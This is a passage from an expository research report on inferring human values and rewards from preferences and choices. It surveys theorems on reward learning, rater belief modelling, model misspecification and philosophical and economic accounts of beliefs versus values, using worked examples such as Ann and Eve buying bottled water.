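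| Score | A, if the person thinks it's a dead end | B, if the person thinks it's a dead end | A, if the person thinks the edges wrap | B, if the person thinks the edges wrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bootstrapped return | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Partial return favours A whatever the person believes, so it can't explain why anyone would choose B. An algorithm that relies on it may mistake something useful for something the person wants for its own sake. For example, if a chess player prefers clips in which the opponent loses a queen, the algorithm may infer that the player values capturing queens, when the player only wants to win.

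Cumulative advantage gives the right choice for both people. But suppose the machine's model correctly says that the edges don't wrap, and the machine assumes the person knows this too. If the person picks A, the machine will infer a large reward at the left end. With bootstrapped return, it can instead infer that the person expects too much from square 1, and keep the reward function unchanged.

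The machine could still get the rewards wrong if changing them and the expected values together made no difference to the person's choices. Reward shaping does this by adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step and subtracting Φ(s) from each V(s). The additions cancel along the clip, as before, and its score changes only by −Φ(s₀). This affects a comparison between two clips only when they start in states with different values of Φ. Comparing clips with different starting states can therefore remove an ambiguity that actions leave open, because people acting in the world can only choose among options that start from their current state.

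### The alignment theorem and its limits

Marklund and Van Roy prove a general result from two axioms. The first is that there is some reward function for which the person always prefers the endless future, or gamble over endless futures, with the higher expected total reward as the discount factor approaches 1.

The second axiom concerns what the person imagines will happen after a clip ends. It requires that there be some policy π and transition probabilities P, realistic or not, such that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future that would follow it under π and P. The starting state must also have no lasting effect on how often each state occurs in the imagined future.

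The theorem is that some pair (r, V) reproduces all the person's preferences between clips, and that in every such pair, r correctly represents their preferences between endless futures. The main idea of the proof is to subtract from each reward the long-run average that the person expects. False beliefs can change this average and the values V, but the average is a single constant, so subtracting it from every step of every endless future doesn't change which future is better.

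Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the edges wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-state clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expectations about the future had more influence on people's choices. It was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the expected values then cancel.

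The method doesn't have to assume what the person believes, partly because clips show outcomes as well as actions. But it does assume that the person's reasoning leads them to choose the clip they prefer more than half the time. Without an assumption like this, the machine couldn't rule out that the person reliably picks the clip they like less, which is the problem of reversed signs that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. The method also doesn't recover the person's beliefs. A person who expects too much from square 1 might think that the edges wrap or that there is more treasure nearby, and V would be the same in both cases.

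Whether a machine learns the right rewards also depends on how people score clips. If people judge by partial return, a machine that assumes bootstrapped return will still learn the right rewards, because it can set every V to zero. If they judge by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs about the environment, none of the three models is guaranteed to recover the right rewards, even from unlimited data. The theorem also requires the person to see every state that matters to them, so it doesn't cover someone who misunderstands the clip.

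### When raters misjudge what they see

In an early experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to have grasped it, so the raters approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting the approval as a response to what the raters thought had happened.

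They describe behaviour by a list of features, each with a weight R for how much the person likes it. The rating and the true value are then

rating = Σ (believed amount of each feature) × R and true value = Σ (actual amount of each feature) × R.

Suppose a reviewer rates computer code only on whether it works and whether it has a security flaw. The reviewer gives 3 to a working program without noticing that it has a flaw. A machine that assumes the reviewer saw the flaw would value working code with a flaw at 3. A machine with access to the reviewer's beliefs would instead infer that working code without a flaw is worth 3, but it would learn nothing about the value of flaws. If the reviewer then gives −5 to another working program after noticing a flaw in it, the second machine can infer that a flaw is worth −8 and correct the value of the first program to −5.

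Lang and Forré prove general conditions under which a person's ratings determine the true value of what happened. The ratings are enough if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the rater at some point believed they saw. The true value remains ambiguous if some change to the feature weights would alter it without altering any rating. An algorithm can therefore infer the values of a rater who makes many mistakes, provided that its model of the rater includes those mistakes and the rater recognises each important feature somewhere.

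It is hard to know exactly what raters believe. Lang and Forré show that a broader model of their beliefs is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal features of large AI models, but have not tested this.

They also give an example of how easily the line between beliefs and values can move. A model could have one feature, "goodness", and treat each rating as the person's belief about how much goodness the behaviour contains. This model fits any ratings. But to specify it, someone would have to know how much goodness each behaviour really contains, which is what the machine was supposed to find out. The method helps only if the features are things like security flaws, which a researcher can identify without already knowing the person's values.

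### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

All these methods rely on a model of the person that is at best approximately right. Steinhardt and Evans warn that machine learning is good at predicting observable quantities but offers less assurance about unobservable ones, such as preferences. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model in which this person loves smoking may predict their behaviour very well, even though it gets their preferences wrong. Rawat and Rust add that any list of features will omit something the person cared about.

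Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that even a tiny error in the model of how a person chooses can make the inferred values badly wrong. In their example, a person picks a number from 0 to 1, and an observer uses the model to infer whether they prefer low or high numbers. The person prefers low numbers, but a quirk makes them a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in the top trillionth of the range. They still do this less than once in a thousand choices, so the model is almost exactly right. But an observer who sees only one such choice will conclude that the person strongly prefers high numbers.

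Hong and colleagues consider this case contrived, since the quirk is located exactly where the observer happens to look. They also prove a more reassuring result:

expected squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × error in the model.

The model's error is the average gap between the predicted and actual probabilities of the person's actions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the values move away from their best estimate. If the model's error is 0.01 and c is 2, the typical error in the values is at most 0.1. If c is 0.02 instead, the limit rises to 1, which is useless for values on a scale from 0 to 1.

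The result requires c to be above zero, and Hong and colleagues also assume that the right model would identify the values uniquely. This excludes cases like Ann and Ben. Their bounds for particular biases can be very loose. One bounds the model's error when a person has false beliefs about what their actions do. With the settings of their map experiments, this bound is about 75,000 times the largest error in those beliefs.

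The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. In simulations with false beliefs, short-sightedness and incomplete learning, a smaller error in the model generally meant a smaller error in the values. The same was true with data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander. However, the only unknown value in that game was the position of the landing site, which is much simpler than what most people care about.

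Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they find that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. The disagreement may be partly due to the favourable conditions that Hong and colleagues assume. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines exactly when each standard model of behaviour tolerates an error, which is more useful than asking whether models in general are accurate enough.

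A bias can even make values easier to infer if the observer knows about it. In an example from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, with rewards of 1 and 4 in different directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which reward they prefer. An observer who thinks the person is rational has no good explanation for the risk.

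## Does a predictive definition of values escape the problem or relabel it?

The methods described so far all must assume something about a person's beliefs or reasoning to show anything about their values. The predictive definition equates values with the information needed to predict a person's preferences across conditions. It seems to need no such assumption, because anyone can check a prediction, but it could mean three quite different things: everything about the person that helps with prediction, only the part that stays fixed while their beliefs and reasoning change, or what they would prefer in one favoured condition.

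### Everything that predicts

Counting everything that helps requires a single smallest summary of a person, and such a summary exists. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved the underlying result for processes that unfold over time. They group histories that lead to the same forecasts. No summary predicts better than this grouping, and no equally predictive summary contains less information. For example, if a 0 in a random string of 0s and 1s is always followed by a 1, and a 1 is equally likely to be followed by either digit, a forecaster needs to remember only the last digit, however long the record is. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extended the method to systems that turn inputs into outputs, which are closer to a person making choices in response to conditions.

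The same idea works for people. Put two people in the same group if

P(y | x, c, first person) = P(y | x, c, second person)

for all options x and conditions c in the range, where y is what the person prefers. Knowing someone's group is enough to predict their preferences. It is also the least that is enough. If some other description predicts perfectly, any two people who fit it get the same predictions, so they belong to the same group. The description therefore determines the group and can't contain less information.

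A planner paired with a reward function is one such description. All planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy fall into the same group, so the definition gives a unique answer where Armstrong and Mindermann found endless ambiguity. But it does this by discarding everything that distinguishes the pairs, which means the smallest summary only relabels the person's policy over the chosen range.

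Ann pays 2 for a bottle of water when nobody has told her anything, and 100q when an official notice lists the risk of contamination as q. We can predict what she pays from the numbers 2 and 100, from her starting belief of 0.02 and her loss of 100, or from that belief and the price of 2. The last pair leaves out her loss, but dividing 2 by 0.02 gives it. All three pairs contain the same information, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one.

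Beliefs and values are even less constrained when the only evidence is how a person ranks pieces of news. For example, someone might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.2. On a scale where tomorrow is worth 1 on average, a wet day is worth 0.5 to them and a dry one 1.125. Multiplying each worth by its probability gives 0.1 and 0.9, which sum to 1 and so behave like a second set of probabilities. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* discusses the possibility of mixing the two sets until nobody can say which are the beliefs. Averaging them, for instance, changes the chance of rain to 0.15, the worth of a wet day to 0.1/0.15 ≈ 0.67 and the worth of a dry day to 0.9/0.85 ≈ 1.06. This averaging turns any worth U into 2U/(1 + U), which rises with U, so the person's ranking of news stays the same.

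The smallest summary can also differ between people with the same values. Eli shares Ann's belief and values but throws notices away unread, so he always pays 2. By this definition, he and Ann have different values because she reads the notices and he doesn't.

Researchers already work with something close to this version. Sorensen and colleagues have a system that predicts people's ratings from short written profiles, and they instruct it to list the "values or beliefs" a person may have. Some of the profiles also include habits and failings, such as "Focus on last turn in the conversation" and "Inconsistency in applying standards". These may well improve the predictions, but few people would call them values. In a survey of American opinion, adding demographic facts to the profiles increased the usable information by about a third. Under this version, any information about a person's answers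 that comes from their party or income would therefore count as part of their values too.

Under a predictive definition, the amount of information in a person's values would also depend on the range of questions. When people rated whether conversations were toxic, assigning each rater to one of eight shared profiles kept 93% of the usable information in their earlier ratings. This was more than individually written profiles kept, even though picking one of eight takes only three bits. For hate speech ratings, eight shared profiles kept only 46%.

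One could try to repair the definition by deleting the beliefs from the summary. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset based on international surveys, takes a similar approach. It includes questions about how people should behave or which goals are worth pursuing, and excludes questions about facts, such as whether an election was rigged. Two people sorted the 59 groups of questions and agreed on 47. That is good agreement, but the sorting relies on human judgment about what a value is, and prediction was supposed to replace that judgment.

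### Whatever stays fixed

A more promising version counts only what stays the same while beliefs and reasoning change. The observer looks for one reward function R that fits every condition c, and lets the beliefs b and the planner (in the narrow sense) vary:

π_c = plan_c(R, b_c) for every c.

This seems to suit Ann. Whatever figure the notice gives, dividing her price by that figure gives 100.

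But Ann's belief could be the constant instead. Perhaps she never believes the notices and always puts the risk at 0.02, but larger numbers make her dread contamination more, so that her loss is 5,000q. A notice of 0.1 would then raise her loss from 100 to 500, and she would pay 0.02 × 500 = 10, exactly as before. In that case, the definition would call her belief a value because it stays fixed.

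The account fits her purchases perfectly, and it is far-fetched only because of what we already know about how people respond to notices. To reject it, an observer has to know that the notices change her beliefs but not her values. The observer could check this by measuring her loss before and after a notice, but they measure her loss by giving her a notice that changes only her beliefs. The definition is therefore circular unless other evidence shows which conditions affect only beliefs. If the beliefs and planner in each condition are unrestricted, every R satisfies the equation, by Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem applied to one condition at a time.

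Commenters on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* had the same trouble with a dog that stops barking because someone pokes it with a hot poker whenever it barks. One view was that the dog now values barking less. Another was that it values avoiding pain as much as ever and has learned that barking leads to pain. Or the poker may have only weakened the connections in the dog's brain that lead to barking, which could count as a change in values or in beliefs. Giving the dog a painkiller might help to distinguish the first two explanations, since a dog that kept quiet because it expected pain would have less reason to do so. But that test assumes that the painkiller doesn't change how much the dog wants to bark.

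Stability is also an unreliable sign of a value. *PLURAL* describes "primitive beliefs", often religious, that people hold with great certainty whatever the evidence. New information won't shift these beliefs, so a stability test would count them as values. Conversely, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards a personal focus, and cites earlier work in which just asking people about their values could change them.

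The same paper describes a person's underlying ranking of values as usually stable, changing gradually over years. So the definition might still work if it refers to that ranking rather than to momentary priorities. But an experimenter who informs people through a chatbot can't assume that a change in their choices comes from the information. A comparison group that chats about something irrelevant would help measure the effect of the chat itself.

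### Ann and Eve

Even if a notice changes nothing but beliefs, the observer still has to know what the reader believes afterwards. Eve is a buyer with a loss of 200, twice as large as Ann's. With no notice she puts the risk at 0.01, so she pays 200 × 0.01 = 2. She also thinks that officials exaggerate, and halves every figure they give. When a notice puts the risk at q, she therefore pays

200 × q/2 = 100q.

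Ann and Eve pay the same with no notice and with every possible notice. An observer who assumes that both believe what they read will calculate a loss of 100 for each. Eve's loss is actually 200, but the observer can never discover this from how they respond to further notices. The mistake matters to a friend who shops for them and knows that the true risk is 0.1. At that risk, a bottle saves Ann an expected loss of 10 and Eve 20, so at a price of 15 the friend should buy one for Eve but not for Ann. Eve herself would refuse it at that price, even after reading a correct notice.

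For any k above 0 and up to 1, a buyer will make the same purchases as Ann if they start with a belief of 0.02k, believe a fraction k of every official figure, and have a loss of 100/k.

A side bet distinguishes Ann from Eve. After a notice of 0.1, Ann will pay 0.10 for a ticket that pays 1 if the water is contaminated, and Eve will pay 0.05. Dividing the price each pays for a bottle by the price she pays for a ticket gives the correct losses, 100 for Ann and 200 for Eve. If a person's values are everything that predicts her choices, Ann and Eve have the same values while the shop sells only water and different values once it also sells tickets.

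The calculation assumes that money is worth the same to a buyer whether or not the water is contaminated. Fay has a loss of 100, like Ann, but she expects many of the town's shops to close if the water is contaminated, which would make money worth half as much to her. She is also slightly sceptical of notices. When she is told the risk is q, she believes it is 2q/(2 + q), and with no notice she believes it is just under 0.02. The table shows what happens after a notice that the risk is 0.1.

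| Buyer | Loss from drinking | Believed risk | Pays for bottle | Pays for ticket | Should pay for bottle if the true risk is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Eve | 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Fay | 100 | 0.095 | 10 | 0.05 | 10.5 |

Eve and Fay make the same choices about bottles and tickets, whichever notice they see and even when they see none. Using the ticket replaces an assumption about whom the buyers trust with an assumption about what money is worth to them. The assumption about money may be easier to defend, but it is still an assumption about values, and the observer has to make it before learning anything from the ticket.

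### Predicting values from other values

If people want most things as a means to a few others, the smallest summary of a person might divide naturally into wants and beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that human values do have this structure. The paper addresses the practical difficulty that people care about far more than they ever get a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx has never had to run away from a scorpion in the bedroom, but would rather not find one there, and is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger, feels the same. This prediction comes from assuming that the cousin cares about health, not from watching anyone's behaviour towards scorpions.

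De Font-Reaulx writes the total value of an outcome o to a person as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Here r(o) is how much the person wants o for its own sake, which is closest to what "values" means here. The impact is how much the person thinks o helps or harms each other outcome x that they care about. In the simplest version, this works out as

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)].

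Suppose Miriam gets a flu shot. Having flu would be 50 units worse for her than not having it, and she thinks the shot cuts her risk from 0.2 to 0.1, so the shot is worth 50 × 0.1 = 5 to her. An observer who knows why she wants it can predict that she will value other protection against flu, and that she will lose interest in the shot if she learns she is immune. An observer who only records that being vaccinated has a reward of 5 can't predict either. De Font-Reaulx thinks inverse reinforcement learning tends to make this mistake, because a single utility function shows how much a person values something but not why.

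This is an advantage for prediction, especially in situations without precedent. De Font-Reaulx accepts that statistics are enough for Spotify to predict which songs someone will like, but not to predict how people would feel about a new kind of catastrophe. Since people largely agree about what causes what, a few basic wants could predict many preferences.

The method still needs the person's beliefs, however. Someone who minds flu ten times as much as Miriam, and thinks the shot cuts the risk from 0.02 to 0.01, will also value it at 5. Nor does the formula rule anything out by itself. For any total values and any beliefs, an observer can make it true by setting

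r(o) = V(o) − Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

For example, the formula fits if Miriam thinks the shot is useless but enjoys being vaccinated, and r is 5. The useful assumption is that people want few things for their own sake, and that a flu shot isn't one of them. That is plausible, and telling Miriam that she is immune would test it, provided the news changes only her beliefs.

The approach could also reveal the difference between Ann and Eve. Suppose each of them watches someone fill one bottle with contaminated water and nine with clean water, then shuffle all ten. Ann should pay up to 10 to avoid drinking from a random bottle, and Eve up to 20, because Eve's distrust of officials doesn't affect what she has seen for herself. An observer who had calculated a loss of 100 for Eve would wrongly predict that she would pay at most 10.

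### A favoured condition

De Font-Reaulx leaves one kind of case open. Suppose a person values smoking only because they falsely believe that it does little harm. Should an AI go by what they want now, or by what they would want if they knew better? Another version of the predictive definition answers this directly. It says that a person's values are what they would prefer in a favoured condition c*, such as being fully informed:

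values = P(y | x, c*, the person), for all options x.

This is close to what a helper needs. The friend who shops for Ann needs to know what she would pay if she believed the truth, but doesn't need to know her loss.

But Eve can hear the truth without believing it. Suppose the true risk is 0.1. She would pay 20 if she believed that figure, but she pays 10 after reading it in a notice, because she halves official figures. The friend can't create the favoured condition by informing her, and can't work out what she would do in it without knowing about the halving. The definition gives the right answer for Eve only if someone has already separated her beliefs from her values. If nobody can create the favoured condition, the friend also faces the usual limits on predicting choices in new settings.

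People can also disagree about which condition to favour. Dora's brother would favour the till, where she buys the bottle, and her friend the back shelf, where she doesn't. Full information wouldn't settle their disagreement, because neither of them thinks she is misinformed.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people read and edit the profiles the system writes about them. They compare this to John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and particular judgments until the two fit together. In effect, this favours the condition where a person has reflected on a description of themselves. Its advantage is that Dora decides, rather than her brother or her friend. But she might delete "enjoys picking things up at the till" because it is untrue or embarrassing, and someone would still have to decide whether the edited profile was better than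 the original. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observations alone can't establish them.

### The sign test

Any definition of values meant to guide a helper should distinguish what a person wants from the opposite. A planner p with a reward function R produces the same policy as the reversed planner −p with −R. The two accounts therefore assign the same probability to every choice, so their prediction scores are equal in every condition.

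The difference matters to someone acting for Ann. If the true risk is 0.1 and a bottle costs 1, buying it is worth 10 − 1 = 9 under her actual reward function and −9 under the reversed one. A helper who thought the two functions equally likely would expect a gain of 0, and so would have no reason to choose between buying the bottle and not buying it, even though the helper could predict Ann perfectly.

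If values are everything that predicts Ann's choices, both accounts belong to the same summary, and the definition gives no way to choose between them. If values are whatever stays fixed across conditions, both R and −R qualify. Defining values as preferences in a favoured condition gets the sign right only if Ann chooses what she wants in that condition rather than the opposite. That assumption is very safe, but it is about how she reasons, and her choices can't confirm it. A helper could avoid the issue by copying whatever Ann would do, but it would then also copy her mistakes about the risk.

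A commenter on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* thought how we divide preferences into beliefs and values was "not that interesting", since behaviour stays the same. The essay's author replied that the division matters to Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which would correct people's beliefs and respect their values. The commenter is right if the goal is only to forecast behaviour, but the division does matter for any attempt to help people by correcting their beliefs.

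### How far modest assumptions can go

A defender of the predictive definition can accept these objections and answer that a helper rarely needs one exact set of values. Suppose an official notice says that the water is certainly contaminated, and Ann and Eve would each pay at most 100 for a bottle of clean water. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, a buyer who weighs the odds correctly, and who values money the same whether or not the water is contaminated, must put the loss from drinking contaminated water at 100 or more. If the observer also assumes that buyers assign at least half of any officially stated probability, the loss is at most 200.

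This is much weaker than assuming that everyone believes every notice, but it is enough for most of the friend's decisions. At a true risk of 0.1, a bottle is worth between 10 and 20 to each of them, so the friend should buy it if the price is below 10 and not if it is above 20. Between those prices the right choice is unclear, though seeing what each buyer would pay to avoid the shuffled bottles could resolve it.

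Armstrong and Mindermann also hope that a few minimal assumptions, combined with enough data, could let us infer a person's preferences. They think people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. Shared assumptions are easier to use, but they can still be wrong.

Defining values as whatever stays fixed when beliefs change also lets evidence count against a proposed answer. Suppose a buyer pays 10 when a notice puts the probability of a loss at 0.1, and 12 when it puts it at 0.2. Dividing price by probability gives losses of 100 and 60, so the observer can no longer assume both that the buyer believes the notices and that the loss is constant. Eve would pass this test, so passing it doesn't prove that the calculated loss is right. But she would fail the tests with tickets or shuffled bottles, and a wrong answer is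 less likely to pass several tests that change beliefs in different ways.

The definition therefore relabels the problem, but makes it easier to work on. Whether a notice changes only Ann's beliefs is a narrower question than what she values, and an experimenter can collect evidence about it using control groups and other sources of information. These tests cannot determine the sign of her values, because the reversed account passes all of them. A helper has to assume from the start that Ann is not trying to get the opposite of what she wants.

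## Which assumptions could settle what counts as a value, and what justifies them?

Hardly anyone would object to assuming that Ann is not trying to get the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that some such assumption is always needed, but it doesn't determine which others to add. The choice matters for people like Dora, who buys a bottle of water when it is by the till but not when it is on a back shelf, and Eve, who halves every risk that officials announce.

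### Assuming that people are reasonable

In the 1970s, the philosopher Donald Davidson studied how someone could interpret a completely unknown language. An interpreter can observe which sentences the speakers accept as true, but this depends on both what the sentences mean and what the speakers believe, much as a purchase depends on both beliefs and values. Davidson proposed working out the meanings by assuming that the speakers are mostly right by the interpreter's own standards, which is called the principle of charity. He thought interpreters had no alternative, because if a creature seemed to be wrong about nearly everything, we would have no reason to think it had beliefs at all.

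David Lewis applied the idea to desires as well in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how to work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. One of Lewis's principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, his version of charity, is that Karl should believe and want roughly what we would if we had lived his life and seen his evidence.

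The first principle isn't enough. Lewis later pointed out that if a set of beliefs and desires fits a person's behaviour, anyone can scramble it into a perverse set that fits equally well. Charity excludes the perverse sets, such as one in which a person wants a long life unless they were born on a Monday. It also excludes the reversed account of Ann, in which she wants to drink contaminated water and keeps failing to.

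But charity leads observers to misread people who are unreasonable. If official notices are usually accurate, believing them is more reasonable than halving their figures. A charitable observer who sees only what Eve pays for bottles will therefore assume that she believes the notices, as Ann does, and put her loss at 100 instead of 200.

In Dora's case, Lewis's two principles conflict. On her brother's account, she has a good reason for buying the water but also a strange desire, since picking things up at the till would have to be worth more than twice as much to her as the water. On her friend's account, her desires are ordinary but she chooses badly. The principles don't settle which fault is worse. Richard Grandy suggested in 1973 that interpreters should instead make people as similar to themselves as possible, mistakes included. This favours the friend's account, provided we have already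 decided that our own purchases at tills are mistakes.

Lewis expected the right principles to leave only one answer. He wrote that if someone found two perfect solutions, this would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. He may be right, but we would still have to find the missing constraints.

### Patterns that predict

Daniel Dennett also assumes that people are reasonable, but justifies the assumption by its success in predicting what they do. To make a prediction, an observer works out which beliefs and desires a person ought to have, given their situation and needs, and then what a rational person with those beliefs and desires would do. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. In his view, having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in this way.

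Beliefs and desires can still be real on this view. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argues that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every item, even if the description contains some errors. In the shop with 1,000 products, Dora's values and the display effect pass this test because describing them both takes far less space than listing her choices.

Both accounts pass the test, so it doesn't settle whether the display effect is a mistake or a pleasure. Dennett accepts consequences like this. He thinks two observers could attribute substantially different beliefs to the same person without any deeper fact making one of them right. But a friend deciding whether to buy Dora a bottle needs to know whether the effect is a mistake or a pleasure.

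Successful prediction doesn't rule out the reversed account of Ann either. The intentional stance rules it out only because the observer starts by assuming that Ann has the desires a person ought to have, which is much the same assumption as Lewis's charity.

### Trusting regret

Armstrong starts instead from the ordinary ways people judge themselves and one another, such as by what they regret. Suppose Dora says on her way home, "I wish I hadn't bought that." If we assume such statements are accurate, skipping the water was worth more to her than buying it, so her friend is right.

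One absurd possibility remains: Dora might always do the opposite of what would get her what she wants. She would then have wanted to skip the water and hide her regret, and failed at both. More evidence makes this less plausible. If she says she is glad of most things she buys, trusting her implies that she usually gets what she wants when she shops. A planner that succeeds at shopping but fails at lying is more complicated than one that succeeds at both. Simplicity can't determine the sign of her values by itself, but it helps once the observer trusts what she says.

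Armstrong acknowledges that people don't always express regret sincerely. Someone might complain about a present to a friend but not to the relative who gave it. An observer could list the circumstances in which to believe people, but simplicity can help less as the list gets longer.

### Copying the assumptions that people share

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong looks for other assumptions by asking why people regard anchoring as a bias. Anchoring is the tendency to pay more for something after hearing a high number, even an irrelevant one. He compares three situations in which a buyer's offer might change:

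- The buyer hears a random number in a quiet classroom.
- The seller compliments or insults the buyer.
- The seller does the same, and the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world.

Armstrong considers it a bias when a random number changes the buyer's offer and perfectly rational when a public insult does, even if the offer changes by the same amount. He places the second change somewhere in between. We judge these cases differently because we think public insults matter to people and random numbers don't. He concludes that rationality is mainly a theory about what doesn't matter. A commenter added that someone who greatly enjoyed anchoring on numbers might reasonably pay for the pleasure. We reject this explanation because we think people don't care about random numbers, but we can't learn that from their choices alone.

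People share many assumptions about one another, such as how to tell that someone is angry, or that being drunk impairs reasoning. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong suggests that a machine could learn these assumptions without anyone having to justify them from first principles. It could then use them to infer any person's values.

Psychologists have begun to study what people assume when they infer someone's preferences from a choice. If someone orders the only boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich, they probably like eggplant, but if that box is also the only one with a cookie, they may just want the cookie. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* reports experiments on inferences like these. In one experiment, participants did not expect others to maximise utility perfectly. A machine that infers values as people do would therefore have to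 copy their views about error as well as their views about desire.

A commenter objected that these shared assumptions are as hard to identify as values, since both are hidden in people's heads. Armstrong agreed that identifying them would be no easier, but didn't think it was impossible. The commenter also worried that a machine that copies how people currently judge what others want would copy their mistakes, including ones they would correct after more thought.

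Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", teach a machine roughly what a preference is. It can then learn the rest from psychology papers, fiction and everything else people have written about themselves. In the pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. The moral preference for purity, for instance, is built partly from the emotion of disgust. The machine would then misclassify new cases, and making it more intelligent would not help, because the categories would be poorly defined.

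Sorensen and colleagues' value profiles offer some support for both scenarios. A language model could write the profiles in ordinary words, but it mixed values with habits and failings.

### Respecting informed choices

Some economists try to avoid attributing values to people at all. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) argue that people's choices should guide a government "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". This is difficult because people choose differently in different circumstances.

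They describe each choice by a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an ancillary condition. This is any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that the person deciding policy treats as irrelevant to welfare, such as the order of the options or the time at which someone chooses. Option x is then unambiguously better than y, written x P* y, if

the person never chooses y from any (X, d) in which x is available.

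If someone would sell an object for $3 in one condition but only for $5 in another, one rule is to conclude that it is worth between $3 and $5 to them. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, under weak assumptions, this rule never ranks options in a circle. They also prove that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

They suggest deciding what belongs in d by asking what would change if someone else made the choice. A red car is still red if a friend chooses it for you, so its colour is a feature of the car. The place where Dora sees the bottle affects only the person choosing, so it is an ancillary condition. Her brother might object that this test excludes the pleasure of picking up the bottle without first checking whether she feels it.

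The rule becomes more informative if some choices don't count. Bernheim and Rangel would discard any choice made by someone who misperceived their options, including what those options would lead to. Suppose a person picks x when they hear the options described, but y when part of the description is written. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide. Similarly, American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way and step in front of a car aren't showing that they want to be hit. Eli, who throws away a correct notice about the water, also has relevant information that he doesn't use. The rule would discard his purchases and rely on what he pays when he knows the risk.

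This defines a mistake fairly precisely, as a choice made under a misunderstanding and contradicted by choices made without one. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, warns that common definitions are circular, because economists identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences, and infer true preferences from choices that aren't mistaken. His alternative depends on the difference between means and ends. Suppose Norma wants a banana but picks a yellow box of pears because she misremembers what is in it. She has misjudged the means, which is the box, but nothing is wrong with her judgment about the end, which is the fruit. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has found many errors about means and none about ends.

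In this report's terms, Bernheim assumes that a helper may correct beliefs but must defer to values. This avoids the circle only if there is evidence of Norma's beliefs other than her choice of box. Asking her or letting her look inside would provide some. The reversed account of Ann isn't a problem for this method, because the method follows her informed choices without interpreting them.

The strongest objection is that people can choose badly without misunderstanding anything. If the display made Dora forget that she has water at home, the rule would discard her purchase. But if she understands her options equally well in both places, both choices count, and the rule gives no answer because they conflict. Letting her decide which choice should count doesn't necessarily help, because that is also a choice made in a particular condition, and someone would have to decide whether to trust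 it over the others. Bernheim and Rangel see no natural place to stop this regress and prefer to accept the ambiguity.

### The inner rational agent

Other economists want a definite answer. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Their standard is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Economists use the term "preference purification" for working out what those choices would be.

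Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that preference purification treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. One of their examples is a coffee mug experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Students who had just received a mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it, while others who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told that you already own the mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but this doesn't show whether the first figure is too high or the second too low.

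Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe but perfect knowledge, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. Infante and colleagues argue that these abilities may still not settle which is more valuable to him, since no rule of reasoning determines how to weigh health against pleasure. If they don't settle it, he can take whichever is more prominent without making a mistake. Removing all of Joe's errors might therefore leave his choices just as dependent on the display.

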